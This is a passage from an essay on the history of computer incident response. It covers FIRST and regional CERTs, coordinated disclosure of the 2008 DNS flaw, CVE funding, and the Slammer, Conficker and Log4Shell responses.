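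FIRST deserves only part of the credit, because many of the most useful relationships were personal or had come out of the election. It also covered much less of the world than it does now, with 188 members in 41 countries the month after the attacks (Houle, 2007, *FIRST*).

### Who could join

A system in which existing members vouch for new ones tends to grow where it already has members. In September 1996, 42 of FIRST's 59 members were American and 13 were European. Japan and Korea had no members until 1998, South America had none until 2002, and Africa had none until 2010. A team in a country without members had to find a sponsor elsewhere, which usually meant traveling to meetings. FIRST held its first annual meeting outside the United States in Germany in 1995, and its first in the Asia-Pacific region in 1999.

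These gaps mattered when the Melissa virus spread by email in March 1999. CERT/CC took calls from Qatar, Singapore, Sweden and elsewhere, and many teams republished its advisory. But when FIRST asked its members how badly the virus had hit them, assembling a worldwide summary took almost four days. Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, who had helped found the German academic team, recalled that most of the global map was blank.

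Slayton and Clarke argue that maintaining computers doesn't have to be local work. They think trust stayed regional because friendships formed among people who lived near each other and could meet often, and because regional bodies with regional aims provided the money. Their evidence fits this well. Europeans found the coordination center in Pittsburgh too many time zones away and started their own, EuroCERT, in 1997. It closed after two years. Some teams thought it was too top-down and competed with their own work, and the teams couldn't agree whether it should handle incidents or just pass on messages.

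In 2000 Kossakowski's and Stikvoort's companies launched Trusted Introducer, a more modest scheme that lasted. It lists European teams and, for a fee, checks whether they follow good practice. By the end of 2001 it had listed 55 teams but accredited only eight. In 2003, 15 Asia-Pacific teams formed their own body, APCERT. It charged no membership fees because the gap between rich and poor members was so wide. A new team could become a general member if nobody objected within seven days. APCERT also translated between members' languages during incidents.

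By 1996, commercial teams made up 39 percent of FIRST's members, and a task force feared that competition and confidentiality agreements with customers would discourage them from sharing information. Slayton and Clarke think this concern faded, partly because many early leaders of university and government teams took jobs at private companies and brought their contacts with them.

FIRST has since grown to more than 820 teams during 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026), and SecurityBrief UK later reported more than 837 teams in 115 countries. Most of FIRST's members serve a company or some other group rather than a country. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, found in 2024 that about 140 countries had a national team. If both counts are right, at least two dozen countries have a national team but no member of FIRST.

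### From university projects to legal duties

Many early teams started because somebody in another country complained. In 1991 two hackers in Denmark tried to break into NASA's computers. NASA told CERT/CC and the computing center that ran the Danish research network, and the center worked with the police to catch the hackers. The network got its own response team that summer.

Australia's team had a similar origin. In 1992 intruders used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA was helping to pay for Australia's internet connection, so the universities risked losing research money if they couldn't stop the attacks. When the Australian government refused to fund a response team, the universities started one themselves on a small budget. AusCERT (2017) dates the team's start to 8 March 1993. The team soon served the whole country.

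Governments gradually took a larger part in national response teams. Korea set up its team in 1996 as part of a national agency, under a law meant to promote the internet economy. That same year, a volunteer working group in Japan became a nonprofit team, with recognition and funding from the trade ministry. The US Department of Homeland Security created US-CERT in 2003, with CERT/CC as a partner. Congress established CISA in 2018, and CISA later retired the US-CERT name. Australia's government launched its own national team in 2010.

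The European Union went further and made national teams a legal requirement. In September 2000, Gorazd Bozic of the Slovenian team, who chaired the European teams' task force, noted that Central and Eastern Europe had almost no teams. He hoped that a European directive might encourage countries preparing to join the EU to set some up. The Network and Information Security (NIS) Directive of 2016 required every member state to designate at least one computer security incident response team (CSIRT). It also created a network in which these teams exchange information and can help each other with cross-border incidents. Operators of essential services, such as power companies and hospitals, had to report serious incidents "without undue delay."

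In 2022 the EU adopted NIS2 to replace the NIS Directive. NIS2 covers many more organizations and sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents. An organization must send an early warning to its national team or another authority within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report within a month after that. The team or authority should reply to the early warning within 24 hours if possible, and offer advice if the organization asks for it.

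These deadlines address a weakness of the voluntary model, in which an embarrassed victim can keep quiet. They can shorten the contact step considerably for organizations that would otherwise have waited weeks. But the deadline runs from when the organization becomes aware of the incident, so an intruder can go unnoticed for six months without the organization missing it. Reporting also takes time from people who are busy with the emergency, and the national team needs enough staff to read the reports. A team that receives thousands of warnings may find it harder to pick out the one that needs a phone call to another country.

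### Secrecy, sanctions and suspended members

Governments bring money and legal powers to response teams, but they also have secrets and enemies. Some national teams now belong to intelligence agencies. BCS's *Transforming cyber incident response* explains that Britain merged two older teams into the National Cyber Security Centre, which acts as the national team. The Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Australia has also put its national cyber security center inside its equivalent of GCHQ.

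This arrangement has advantages, because intelligence agencies employ many skilled people and often know things about attackers that nobody else does. However, they also break into foreign computers, so they may want to keep a newly discovered flaw secret and use it. A foreign team might hesitate to report one to them. The agency's staff may also know who is behind an attack but be unable to say so because the information is classified. It's hard to tell how often these problems slow a response, since there is no record of the reports that nobody sent.

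Sanctions have had more visible effects. In September 2019 FIRST suspended the Chinese equipment maker Huawei after the United States changed its export rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2019) attributes this to uncertainty about whether information shared among members counted as a restricted export of technology. FIRST said it regretted the decision and wanted companies such as Huawei to be able to take part. According to Fierce Network, Huawei lost access to members' discussions of security threats and to an automated system for sharing information about malware. This could have slowed its repairs to its own products, whose users at the time included rural American telephone companies.

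More suspensions followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Russian security company Kaspersky (2022) announced on 28 March that FIRST had temporarily suspended the company's team for industrial systems, and called this a blow to the principle of trust. The European directory run by TF-CSIRT, the task force Bozic had chaired, lists RU-CERT's accreditation as suspended. RU-CERT handles incidents across Russia. CovertAction Magazine, a partisan outlet hostile to American foreign policy, reports that FIRST also suspended RU-CERT and the Russian central bank's response team. It also claims that the United States works in FIRST through organizations controlled by intelligence services. The magazine is a weak source for that claim, but a response team can lose foreign cooperation if people believe such claims, even without good evidence.

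FIRST has a reasonable case for suspending teams from a hostile country, because members share details of attacks and unrepaired flaws, and a team that answers to a government at war may have to hand these over. But suspension also makes contact between teams less reliable. If an attack on a Polish hospital comes through a hijacked computer in Moscow, the Polish team can still find RU-CERT's address, but it can no longer assume that the people there will help or keep the matter confidential.

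Teams can keep cooperating despite political hostility. In the early 2000s, nationalist hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese networks over wartime grievances. Even so, Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams held a joint exercise in 2004, a year before their governments agreed that they should cooperate.

Countries have also tried to protect response teams from conflicts between states. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Estonia, agreed on voluntary norms for behavior in cyberspace. Under one of these norms, a state should not harm the information systems of another state's authorized emergency response teams or use its own teams for malicious activity abroad. Medics in war are similarly protected from attack and barred from fighting.

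The norm is not binding, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a team inside an intelligence agency was following its second part. It also doesn't prohibit suspending a team from a forum, because suspension does not harm the team's computers. FIRST has begun working with a new UN body, the Global Cybersecurity Mechanism, to bring responders' practical experience into talks between governments.

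## Coordinated disclosure and the DNS flaw of 2008

Contacts between response teams are also useful before an attack. If a researcher finds a flaw in a widely used program and publishes it, attackers learn how to use it before users have a patch. But if she tells only the maker, it can put off the repair because its customers don't know about the flaw. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, with private notice first and publication later. In 2008 CERT/CC and a group of engineers used it for a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into addresses, and CERT/CC measured how quickly people installed the patches.

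### The dispute over publishing flaws

Security specialists had fought over disclosure for more than a decade before CERT/CC set a deadline in 2000, according to ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000). Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish flaws immediately and in detail. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that users can't protect themselves from flaws they don't know about, and that public embarrassment pushes companies to fix their software. The Morris worm is a good example for their side, since people had warned Berkeley about sendmail's debugging option and the next release still had it switched on.

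Supporters of secrecy replied that many attackers can't find flaws themselves and wait for someone else to publish one. Publication helps all these attackers immediately, but it helps only the users who hear the news and act on it.

Which side is right depends on facts the finder usually doesn't have. If attackers are already using the flaw, secrecy mostly protects them. If nobody else knows about it and the maker is working hard on a patch, publishing early does little good.

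CERT/CC was more secretive at first. It had issued advisories only for flaws it considered particularly serious and in need of immediate attention, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes*. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, announced the 45-day disclosure deadline, which took effect on 9 October 2000 and applied in principle to every reported flaw. He posted the announcement to Bugtraq, a mailing list where people often published flaws in full. CERT/CC still refused to publish exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in.

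CERT/CC defends publishing flaws on schedule, even when no patch exists, by arguing that if nobody publishes them responsibly, the people who find them often feel they have to go public themselves to force the vendor to act, sometimes with a working exploit. The deadline therefore also reassures finders that they don't need to do this.

Before publication, CERT/CC shares the details with people it trusts who can help with the solution, including makers whose products turn out not to have the flaw. It may also tell its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure that it thinks are at risk. A power company can prepare before the news is out, while an ordinary business has to wait. Each additional recipient also increases the risk of a leak.

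Other organizations have chosen different deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team founded in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to release a patch. Since 2021, if the maker meets that deadline, it has usually held back the technical details for another 30 days so that users can install the patch. A longer deadline allows more careful testing, but if an attacker finds the same flaw on day 10, users may be exposed for much longer.

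### Does publication speed up patches?

The best-known evidence comes from a 2006 paper by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that published information about flaws, to compare how quickly software makers patched public flaws and those still secret. The data cover 2001 to 2003, according to The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering research.

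Disclosing a flaw made companies an estimated 137 percent more likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a company had a 10 percent chance of finishing the patch for a secret flaw in a particular week, publishing the flaw would raise that chance to about 24 percent. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

Even so, immediate disclosure isn't necessarily best for users. If a company would have taken 60 days to patch a secret flaw, publishing it at once might produce a patch in 31 days, but attackers would know about the flaw for all 31. A deadline is meant to put some of the same pressure on the company without telling attackers about the flaw right away, because the company knows from the start that the flaw will be published. The 29-day figure measures the effect of publication, so it can't show how well deadlines work.

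Arora and colleagues also found that companies responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. They suggest that CERT/CC communicated better with companies and gave them useful analysis. If so, a coordinator that writes no patches can still speed them up. But CERT/CC turns down minor cases, so part of the difference may be that it took on flaws that companies would have fixed quickly anyway.

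All of these estimates are less certain because nobody assigned flaws to publication or secrecy at random. The Shape of Code plotted the data as a survival curve, showing the share of flaws still unpatched as time passes, and describes it as conflicting with the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. A simple plot like this can mislead. Arora and colleagues found that makers patch severe flaws faster, so if finders reported severe flaws privately more often than minor ones, secrecy would seem to produce faster patches than it does. Their statistical model is meant to separate these influences, and the conclusion depends a good deal on how well it does so. The software business has also changed since 2003, when automatic updates were much less common.

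### What Kaminsky found

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as www.example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. When somebody types in the name of her bank's website, her computer requests the address from a server called a resolver, which her internet provider or employer usually runs. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it requests it from the bank's own name server. It then stores the answer for a while and sends it to any other computer that requests it.

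An attacker can try to send the resolver a false answer before the real one arrives. To make this harder, the resolver attaches a number from 0 to 65,535 to each query and accepts only an answer with the same number, so the attacker has to guess it. Engineers had known about this kind of attack, called cache poisoning, for years. It didn't seem very dangerous, because if the real answer arrived first, the resolver stored it and the attacker had to wait until it expired and the resolver sent another query.

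In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security company IOActive, found a way to avoid the wait. The attacker asks the resolver for names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com, then 2.example.com. The resolver has none of these stored, so every question starts a new race. The attacker's false answers also contain an extra record with a false address for the real site. As soon as one guess is right, the resolver stores the extra record and sends everyone who asks it for the real site to the attacker's computer.

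If the attacker can fit 100 guesses into each race, his chance of winning a race is 100 in 65,536. He therefore needs about 655 races on average, and a computer can start that many very quickly.

The patch made the guess harder. Many resolvers had sent all their questions from the same port, a numbered channel on the computer. After the patch, a resolver picked a port at random for each question from roughly 16,000 possibilities, so the attacker had to guess the port as well. This raised the number of combinations from 65,536 to about 1.07 billion, and the same attacker would need nearly 11 million races. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008), a case study by a member of CERT's staff, called this an interim fix because it made the attack much harder without ruling it out.

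### A phone call and a secret meeting

Kaminsky took the problem to Paul Vixie, who had spent years developing BIND, the most widely used DNS software. In MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet*, Vixie recalls that Kaminsky explained the flaw over the phone in 20 seconds and answered Vixie's objections in another 20. Vixie then asked him never to repeat it over an insecure cell phone. During the Morris worm outbreak, by contrast, Edward Wang's explanation of the finger attack sat unread in a colleague's mailbox for more than 12 hours.

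A small number of people received private notices on 19 March, the date Faber gives for CERT's first contact. On 31 March, DNS experts, US officials and engineers from companies including Microsoft and Cisco met secretly at Microsoft's campus in Redmond, Washington. They heard the details and discussed a solution and a timetable.

The flaw was in the design of DNS, so products from many makers had it. If one company had released its patch in April, that would have drawn attention to everyone else's unpatched products. The participants therefore wanted all the makers, including those who weren't in the room, to release their patches on the same day.

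CERT/CC had to find the makers of DNS software without revealing the flaw. It first sent companies a survey that gave no details and asked whether they had written their own DNS software. A second message contained the technical explanation and the timetable. CERT/CC contacted about 150 makers in all, encrypting its messages with PGP and keeping track of them in its own contact software.

Most makers released patches on 8 July, 111 days after the first notices. This was more than twice CERT/CC's usual 45 days, but the policy allows more time for flaws that require changes to a standard. The security company Sophos wrote that week that people had tried something similar before, with a protocol for managing network equipment, but had never really succeeded.

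### From the patches to the first attacks

Attackers often find a flaw by comparing a program before and after it is patched. But Securosis (2008), a research firm whose founder interviewed Kaminsky, explained on the day the DNS patch was released that the fix didn't immediately reveal the flaw. Choosing ports at random is a sensible precaution against many kinds of forgery, so it gave little hint of Kaminsky's trick. He planned to keep the details secret until he presented them at the Black Hat security conference in early August, which would give people about 30 days to install the patches.

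Because so many makers published on the same day, it wasn't obvious that they were all describing the same flaw. On an open-source security mailing list, people discussed whether the BIND notice and another announcement concerned one flaw or two. A contributor calling himself The Fungi (2008) replied that he understood it to be a coordinated release by several makers.

A CVE number identifies the same flaw across different makers' products. The public record for CVE-2008-1447, which GCVE's *CVE-2008-1447* reproduces, lists BIND, Microsoft's DNS software and other products under one number. An administrator can search for that number to see which of her systems need attention, even if each maker describes the flaw differently. A maker can assign a number to a flaw in its own product if the CVE program has authorized it to. CERT/CC assigns one when no affected maker has that authority, when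 the maker declines, or when several makers are involved and it is unclear who should assign it.

Kaminsky's secret lasted 13 days after the release. According to the timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers, he explained the flaw in confidence to some skeptical colleagues on 9 July. On 21 July another security specialist published a largely correct guess about the flaw on his blog. The security company Matasano then confirmed the guess in a post it had already prepared. It soon withdrew the post, but by then the attack was public.

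Working exploits appeared on 23 July. By 30 July CERT had confirmation that attackers were using the flaw, and PCWorld reported that they had poisoned an AT&T server, which affected the author of the first exploit, among others.

### How quickly people installed the patch

Faber could identify unpatched computers by watching their DNS traffic, because they sent repeated queries from the same port, while patched computers kept changing ports.

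He found that 70 percent of home users' computers were vulnerable at the start of his measurements and 47 percent after the first weekend. Little changed in the second week, and patching had mostly finished within a month. Among organizations' servers, 62 percent were vulnerable at the start. That share fell by about 10 points in the first week and then by about 8 points a week, reaching 25 percent after a month. At those rates, roughly 45 percent of the servers were still vulnerable when the secret leaked, and more than a third when CERT confirmed the attacks.

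These figures come from the traffic Faber could observe, so they may not describe the whole internet. They still show that adoption was slow despite heavy publicity and patches that were ready on the first day.

| Step | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | First private notices to the meeting in Redmond | 12 days |
| Diagnosis and decision | Experts examined the flaw and discussed a fix and a date | Largely at the meeting |
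| Repair | CERT/CC reached about 150 makers, and they prepared patches | 14 weeks |
| Adoption | Users and administrators installed the patches | 4 weeks, with a quarter of servers left over |

The contact network mainly saved time in reaching people, diagnosing the flaw and deciding what to do. Kaminsky could reach someone who immediately understood the problem, and the people whose cooperation he needed met in person 12 days after the first notices. Without the network, he would have had to find 150 vendors himself and convince each one that he was serious.

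The network didn't make repair or adoption quick, and agreeing on a single date probably delayed some patches, because makers who finished early had to wait for the others. But releasing the patches separately could have been worse. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws that affected products from several makers and found that the median gap between the first patch and the last ranged from 35 days to more than a year. During such a gap, attackers can learn about the flaw from the first patch and attack customers who are still waiting for theirs.

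The network's largest contribution may have been keeping the flaw from attackers while the software makers worked on a patch. The response took months, but the first known attacks came more than four months after the first notices, when most of the computers Faber observed already had the patch. Faber concludes that the long private period added only minimal risk. He had the benefit of hindsight, though, and the participants couldn't know in April whether somebody else had found the same flaw. He also considers the planned 30 days between patch and publication sufficient. That judgment seems generous, because a quarter of the servers were still vulnerable when the 30 days ended.

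### The funding scare of April 2025

Much of the disclosure system depends on a few organizations. One is MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that runs the CVE program under a contract funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. The program nearly lost that contract in April 2025. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported MITRE's warning that it would expire on the 16th. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, compared losing CVE to tearing out the card catalog from every library at once.

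CISA extended the contract for 11 months, to 16 March 2026. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) put the value of the expiring contract at $57.8 million. Meanwhile, members of the program's board announced a nonprofit CVE Foundation, which they hoped would make CVE less dependent on a single government, according to eSecurity Planet's *Funding Crisis Averted*.

CISA later denied that money had been the problem. Matt Hartman, then acting head of its cybersecurity division, called it a "contract administration issue" that CISA had resolved before the contract lapsed, but a MITRE vice president had credited CISA with finding "incremental funding" to keep the program running. Either way, companies around the world had about a day's notice that a system they relied on might stop.

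The immediate danger to CVE's funding seems to have passed. In January 2026 the board was told that there would be "no funding cliff in March," according to a CSO article reposted by longform.social (2026). The article, which is excerpted in ThreatBeat's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), also cites unnamed sources who believed that CISA had moved CVE to a protected line in its budget.

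Supporters in Congress also wanted to write CISA's role into law through an addition to the annual defense bill, as DiMolfetta reported in June 2026 in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*. By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the CVE program from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law would make it harder for CISA to drop CVE, but the program would still depend on one country's government.

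The program must also handle more reports, partly because AI tools help people find flaws. By 18 September 2026, it had published more than 67,000 entries that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Four days later, CISA published a framework for improving the entries' quality. It proposed metrics such as how often entries need correcting after publication, but set no targets or deadlines.

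### The guide of July 2026

Coordinated disclosure still often fails at the first step because a researcher can't find anyone to report a flaw to. On 15 July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency, Japan's JPCERT/CC and the national cyber security centers of the Netherlands and Britain published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide for companies that make software or run online services.

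Much of the advice is about contact. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) lists the main recommendations. A company should publish a policy that invites reports from anyone, and put its contact details in a standard file called security.txt on its website. It should acknowledge a report, ideally within two or three business days, and keep reports out of the ordinary customer support queue, where staff may overlook them or reveal them by accident. (CISA had recently learned this from its own failure to answer a researcher who found its leaked keys.)

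The agencies also want companies to promise they won't treat good-faith research as illegal hacking, because a researcher who fears a lawsuit may keep quiet. They advise against blanket confidentiality agreements and silent fixes, in which a company repairs a flaw without telling anyone. A silent fix may avoid alerting attackers, but customers have no particular reason to install it quickly. The agencies also advise companies to give CVE numbers even to flaws their own staff find.

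A small company may not have the staff to do all this. WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) notes that the guide lets small companies use an outside coordinator, such as CISA, to supplement or replace their own programs.

The guide is only advice, but the law requires some organizations to follow part of it. A CISA directive already requires civilian federal agencies to publish disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act extends the obligation to suppliers operating in the EU.

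## Slammer, Conficker and Log4Shell: where response stayed slow

By 2003, response teams had a network of vetted contacts and a routine for getting flaws fixed before attackers heard of them. Attackers still broke into large numbers of computers through flaws that software makers had already fixed. Two worms, Slammer in 2003 and Conficker in 2008, exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used free software, was still turning up in programs years after volunteers fixed it in December 2021. In all three cases, the slow step was adopting the fix, though for different reasons.

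### Slammer: six months of warning and ten minutes of spread

In 2002 David Litchfield of Next Generation Security Software found that an attacker could take over a Microsoft database server by sending a malformed message to port 1434, where the server told other computers how to reach its databases. He reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft (2002) published a patch on 24 July and advised installing it immediately. AusCERT, the Australian team, relayed the notice the next day in *ESB-2002.364* (2002). On 29 July CERT/CC (2002) published its own warning and suggested blocking outside access to the port as a workaround.

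The disclosure system had worked very well so far. But shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, 25 January 2003, 185 days after the patch, somebody released a worm that exploited the flaw.

Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet. The 2001 worm Code Red had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for a reply, so it spent most of its time waiting. A server infected with Slammer sent copies to random addresses as fast as its line allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, against 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines in total, and within ten minutes it had reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet.

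At Slammer's initial rate of one doubling every 8.5 seconds, going from one infected machine to 75,000 would take about 16.2 doublings, or 138 seconds. The real worm took longer because it clogged the lines it was spreading over. Suppose a network operator had noticed it when 1 percent of those machines, or 750, were infected. At the initial rate, this would have happened about 81 seconds after the release, and the other 99 percent would have been infected within another minute. Even on the slower real timetable, the operator would have had less than nine minutes to work out what was happening, reach the right people and get networks all over the world to block the port. At Code Red's pace, the same 16.2 doublings would take ten hours, which would leave much more time to contact people.

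People responded quickly by ordinary standards. Many sites were blocking port 1434 within an hour. At 07:50 UTC, almost 3 a.m. his time, Stewart (2003), in *SQL Server Worm?*, gave other network operators a one-line rule for blocking the port and reported that restarting his server had stopped it from sending out the worm. The British government's team marked an updated alert with the time 13:50, according to AusCERT's *ESB-2003.0054* (2003). CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2003-04 MS-SQL Server Worm* (2003) went out at 17:01 UTC, eleven and a half hours after the worm appeared.

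Even an advisory sent after 30 minutes would have prevented almost no infections. CERT/CC warned that blocking the port would limit the damage from infected machines but would not protect anyone from infection.

Limiting the damage was still worth doing. Slammer did its harm by flooding networks with traffic, and carried no instructions to destroy or steal anything. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) describes canceled flights, failed cash machines, and failed data-entry terminals at the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington. Blocking the port that the worm used relieved the flood and disrupted little else, because hardly any important traffic used that port. If the worm had used the port for web pages, operators would have had to choose between letting the flood continue and blocking web traffic.

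Moore and colleagues also point out that a better-designed worm could have stopped sending after ten minutes and left 75,000 machines ready to receive commands. People might then have needed hours or days just to notice the attack. Moore and colleagues conclude that defenses against worms this fast have to be automatic.

The other option was to install the patch during the preceding six months. This was harder than it sounds because Microsoft also shipped a small version of the database inside other products, including Visual Studio, a tool for programmers, so people could be running it without having chosen to install a database. CERT/CC added a link to a list of programs that contained it only on 5 February 2003, after the worm had spread.

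The patch was also awkward to install. It left out another fix that the server needed for normal operation. Administrators who installed that fix afterwards had to answer "no" when the installer offered to overwrite files, or they would undo the protection. Microsoft clarified the order of installation on 31 January, six days after the outbreak. Nobody measured how many of the 75,000 machines were vulnerable for reasons like these and how many were vulnerable because their owners hadn't got round to patching.

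### Conficker's daily list of names

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft published an emergency patch for a Windows flaw that attackers were already using. Many of the relevant experts heard about the flaw at once because they were at a conference on botnets (networks of hijacked computers that one person controls remotely), which ended that day. Conficker appeared 29 days after the patch. In January 2009 the security company Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report paid for by the Department of Homeland Security.

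A hijacked computer is useful to an attacker only if he can send it commands. Most earlier botnets checked for commands at a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders learned to block. Every machine infected with Conficker calculated the same new list of 250 domain names each day. Conficker's author could run the same calculation, register one of the names and post commands there.

Defenders who reverse-engineered the worm could also work out the lists in advance. But they had to keep the author from getting any of the 250 domain names each day, because he needed only one to send the worm instructions. They could not use a domain they controlled to make the worm delete itself, because it accepted only instructions signed with the author's secret key.

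Blocking domain names required the help of registries, the organizations that run endings such as .com or .cn. At first, researchers bought the names. By late January 2009, a company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 a day with its own money, and it asked ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, for financial relief. A few months earlier, the security company FireEye had used the same method against another botnet, Srizbi, but lost control after about two weeks because it couldn't afford to continue.

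On 3 February several of the people involved met in Atlanta, at a conference organized for another purpose. They included ICANN's senior managers; an FBI agent; Paul Vixie, who had helped to organize the DNS repair the year before; and representatives of Microsoft and the three companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz. The three companies agreed to block the names, and ICANN later waived its fees. China's registry agreed quickly when asked. By 12 February, when Microsoft announced what became the Conficker Working Group, its members had secured every name on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

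The group that responded to Conficker was made up of volunteers, most of whom already knew each other. CERT/CC asked one of the registries to help (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*), but no standing team ran the response. Federal money had paid for some of the best analysis of the worm, so one member was too harsh in describing the US government's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge." The Atlanta meeting took place 74 days after the worm appeared, so having a contact network didn't mean that anyone used it promptly.

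### A hundred registries in three weeks

Conficker's author was evidently watching the defenders' work. In late February, researchers found a new version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 country-code endings. Each infected machine would try only 500 of them, so if the author got control of even one name despite the defenders, each machine would have a 1 percent chance of trying it that day. Out of a million infected machines, about 10,000 would receive the author's orders. The new version could then pass those orders directly from one infected machine to another, without using domain names.

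The group had less than three weeks to enlist the registries. ICANN had never tried to reach all of them in an emergency, and Piscitello reports that some of its contact details were wrong or led to people with no authority to act. Some registries wouldn't block names without a court order, but the list changed every day, so waiting even one day for an order could leave names unblocked. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority eventually cooperated, and nothing happened on 1 April.

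About a week later the worm's author bypassed the blockade by using the direct links between machines running the new version. He installed a spam-sending program and fake antivirus software designed to frighten people into paying for it. This add-on removed itself on 3 May. When The Rendon Group finished its report, investigators had seen no further updates from him and didn't know who he was.

### What the group counted as success and failure

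The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group. All but one considered the effort a success, or a qualified success, at slowing the worm and keeping its author from using the botnet for a serious attack. But they were judging their own work, and they also reviewed the draft report. The worm's author may never have planned a serious attack, or the publicity may have scared him off. According to the report, he doesn't seem to have tried his hardest.

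The lapses in blocking domain names are the best evidence that the blocking worked. In March, human error left a few names unregistered (the report gives two in one place and three in another), which let more machines upgrade to the new version. So the worm's author was ready to use an open name when he could find one. Nearly a million machines upgraded altogether, but several million stayed on the older versions and received no new instructions.

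Members called the group's record on cleaning up infected machines an "absolute failure" and a "complete failure." One thought the task was impossible and the group should never have taken it on. The estimates over time support these judgments.

| Date | Estimated infections | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2008 | 1 to 1.5 million computers | SRI International |
| Peak | 15 million computers; others thought this too high, but nearly all said more than 5 million | F-Secure, a security company |
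| October 2009 | About 7 million computers | Shadowserver Foundation |
| About November 2009 | 5 to 13 million computers, older versions only | Conficker Working Group |
| 2015 | Nearly 1 million computers | Delft University of Technology |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because researchers counted internet addresses and then had to guess how many computers were behind them, but the slow decline is still clear. The 2015 figure comes from *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), which studied the machines still contacting the defenders' servers six years after the worm's author had lost control of the domain names.

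Conficker itself caused some of the delay. It switched off automatic updates, blocked the websites of antivirus companies and deleted the saved settings that would have let a user roll back the infection. It also used little of the computer's capacity. People had noticed the Morris worm because it slowed machines drastically, but a computer with Conficker seemed to work normally, so its owner had no particular reason to check for an infection. Infected USB drives could bring the worm back after a cleanup. Many people with pirated copies of Windows couldn't get the patch or were reluctant to ask for it.

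National programs to help people clean their computers don't seem to have made much difference. The Register (2015) quotes the Delft researchers as finding it "somewhat surprising, and disappointing" to see no evidence that the leading programs, including those in Australia, Germany and Ireland, had any effect. Differences between countries in factors such as the use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation.

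Asghari and colleagues also suggest that some internet providers didn't bother to clean up infected machines because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. If so, the working group's success at blocking the botnet's author removed one reason to repair them. The machines were still easy targets for other attackers. According to The Register, about 284,000 of them also had GameOver Zeus, a program that criminals used to steal from bank accounts.

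### Log4Shell: a flaw inside other people's software

Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to log what they do. In 2021 it had a flaw, known as Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a program by getting it to log a certain line of text. Typing the text into a login box could be enough. Log4j would treat it as an instruction to fetch code from the attacker's server, and the program would run that code.

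An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the Log4Shell flaw on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j. A working exploit became public on 9 December. Apache released a corrected version by the next day, about 16 days after the report, but attackers around the world were already trying to exploit the flaw. The internet company Cloudflare later found traces of an attempted exploit on 1 December, so someone outside the private discussion had known about the flaw for more than a week before the public exploit appeared. The first fix was incomplete. Apache issued three more versions before the end of the month, and careful administrators had to repeat much of the work each time.

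Sixteen days is fast for a volunteer project and well within CERT/CC's usual 45 days. News of the flaw also spread very quickly. Yet in July 2022 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts whose first case was Log4Shell, concluded that vulnerable copies would remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer.

The board's reasoning starts from the fact that few people install Log4j themselves. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling program that includes a reporting tool, which in turn includes Log4j. The hospital may not know Log4j is there. The ordinary fix requires the tool's developers to release a new version, then the program's maker to build and test an update that uses it, and then the hospital to install that update. If each step takes a month, the hospital is safe after three months, and if either supplier has gone out of business, it may never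 be. Apache couldn't warn everyone directly, because nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j.

That December, Google researchers found more than 35,000 affected packages in the main public library of Java components, about 8 percent of the total. In over 80 percent of them, Log4j was more than one layer down in the chain of dependencies. Even finding the copies took a lot of work, and one federal cabinet department told the board that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response.

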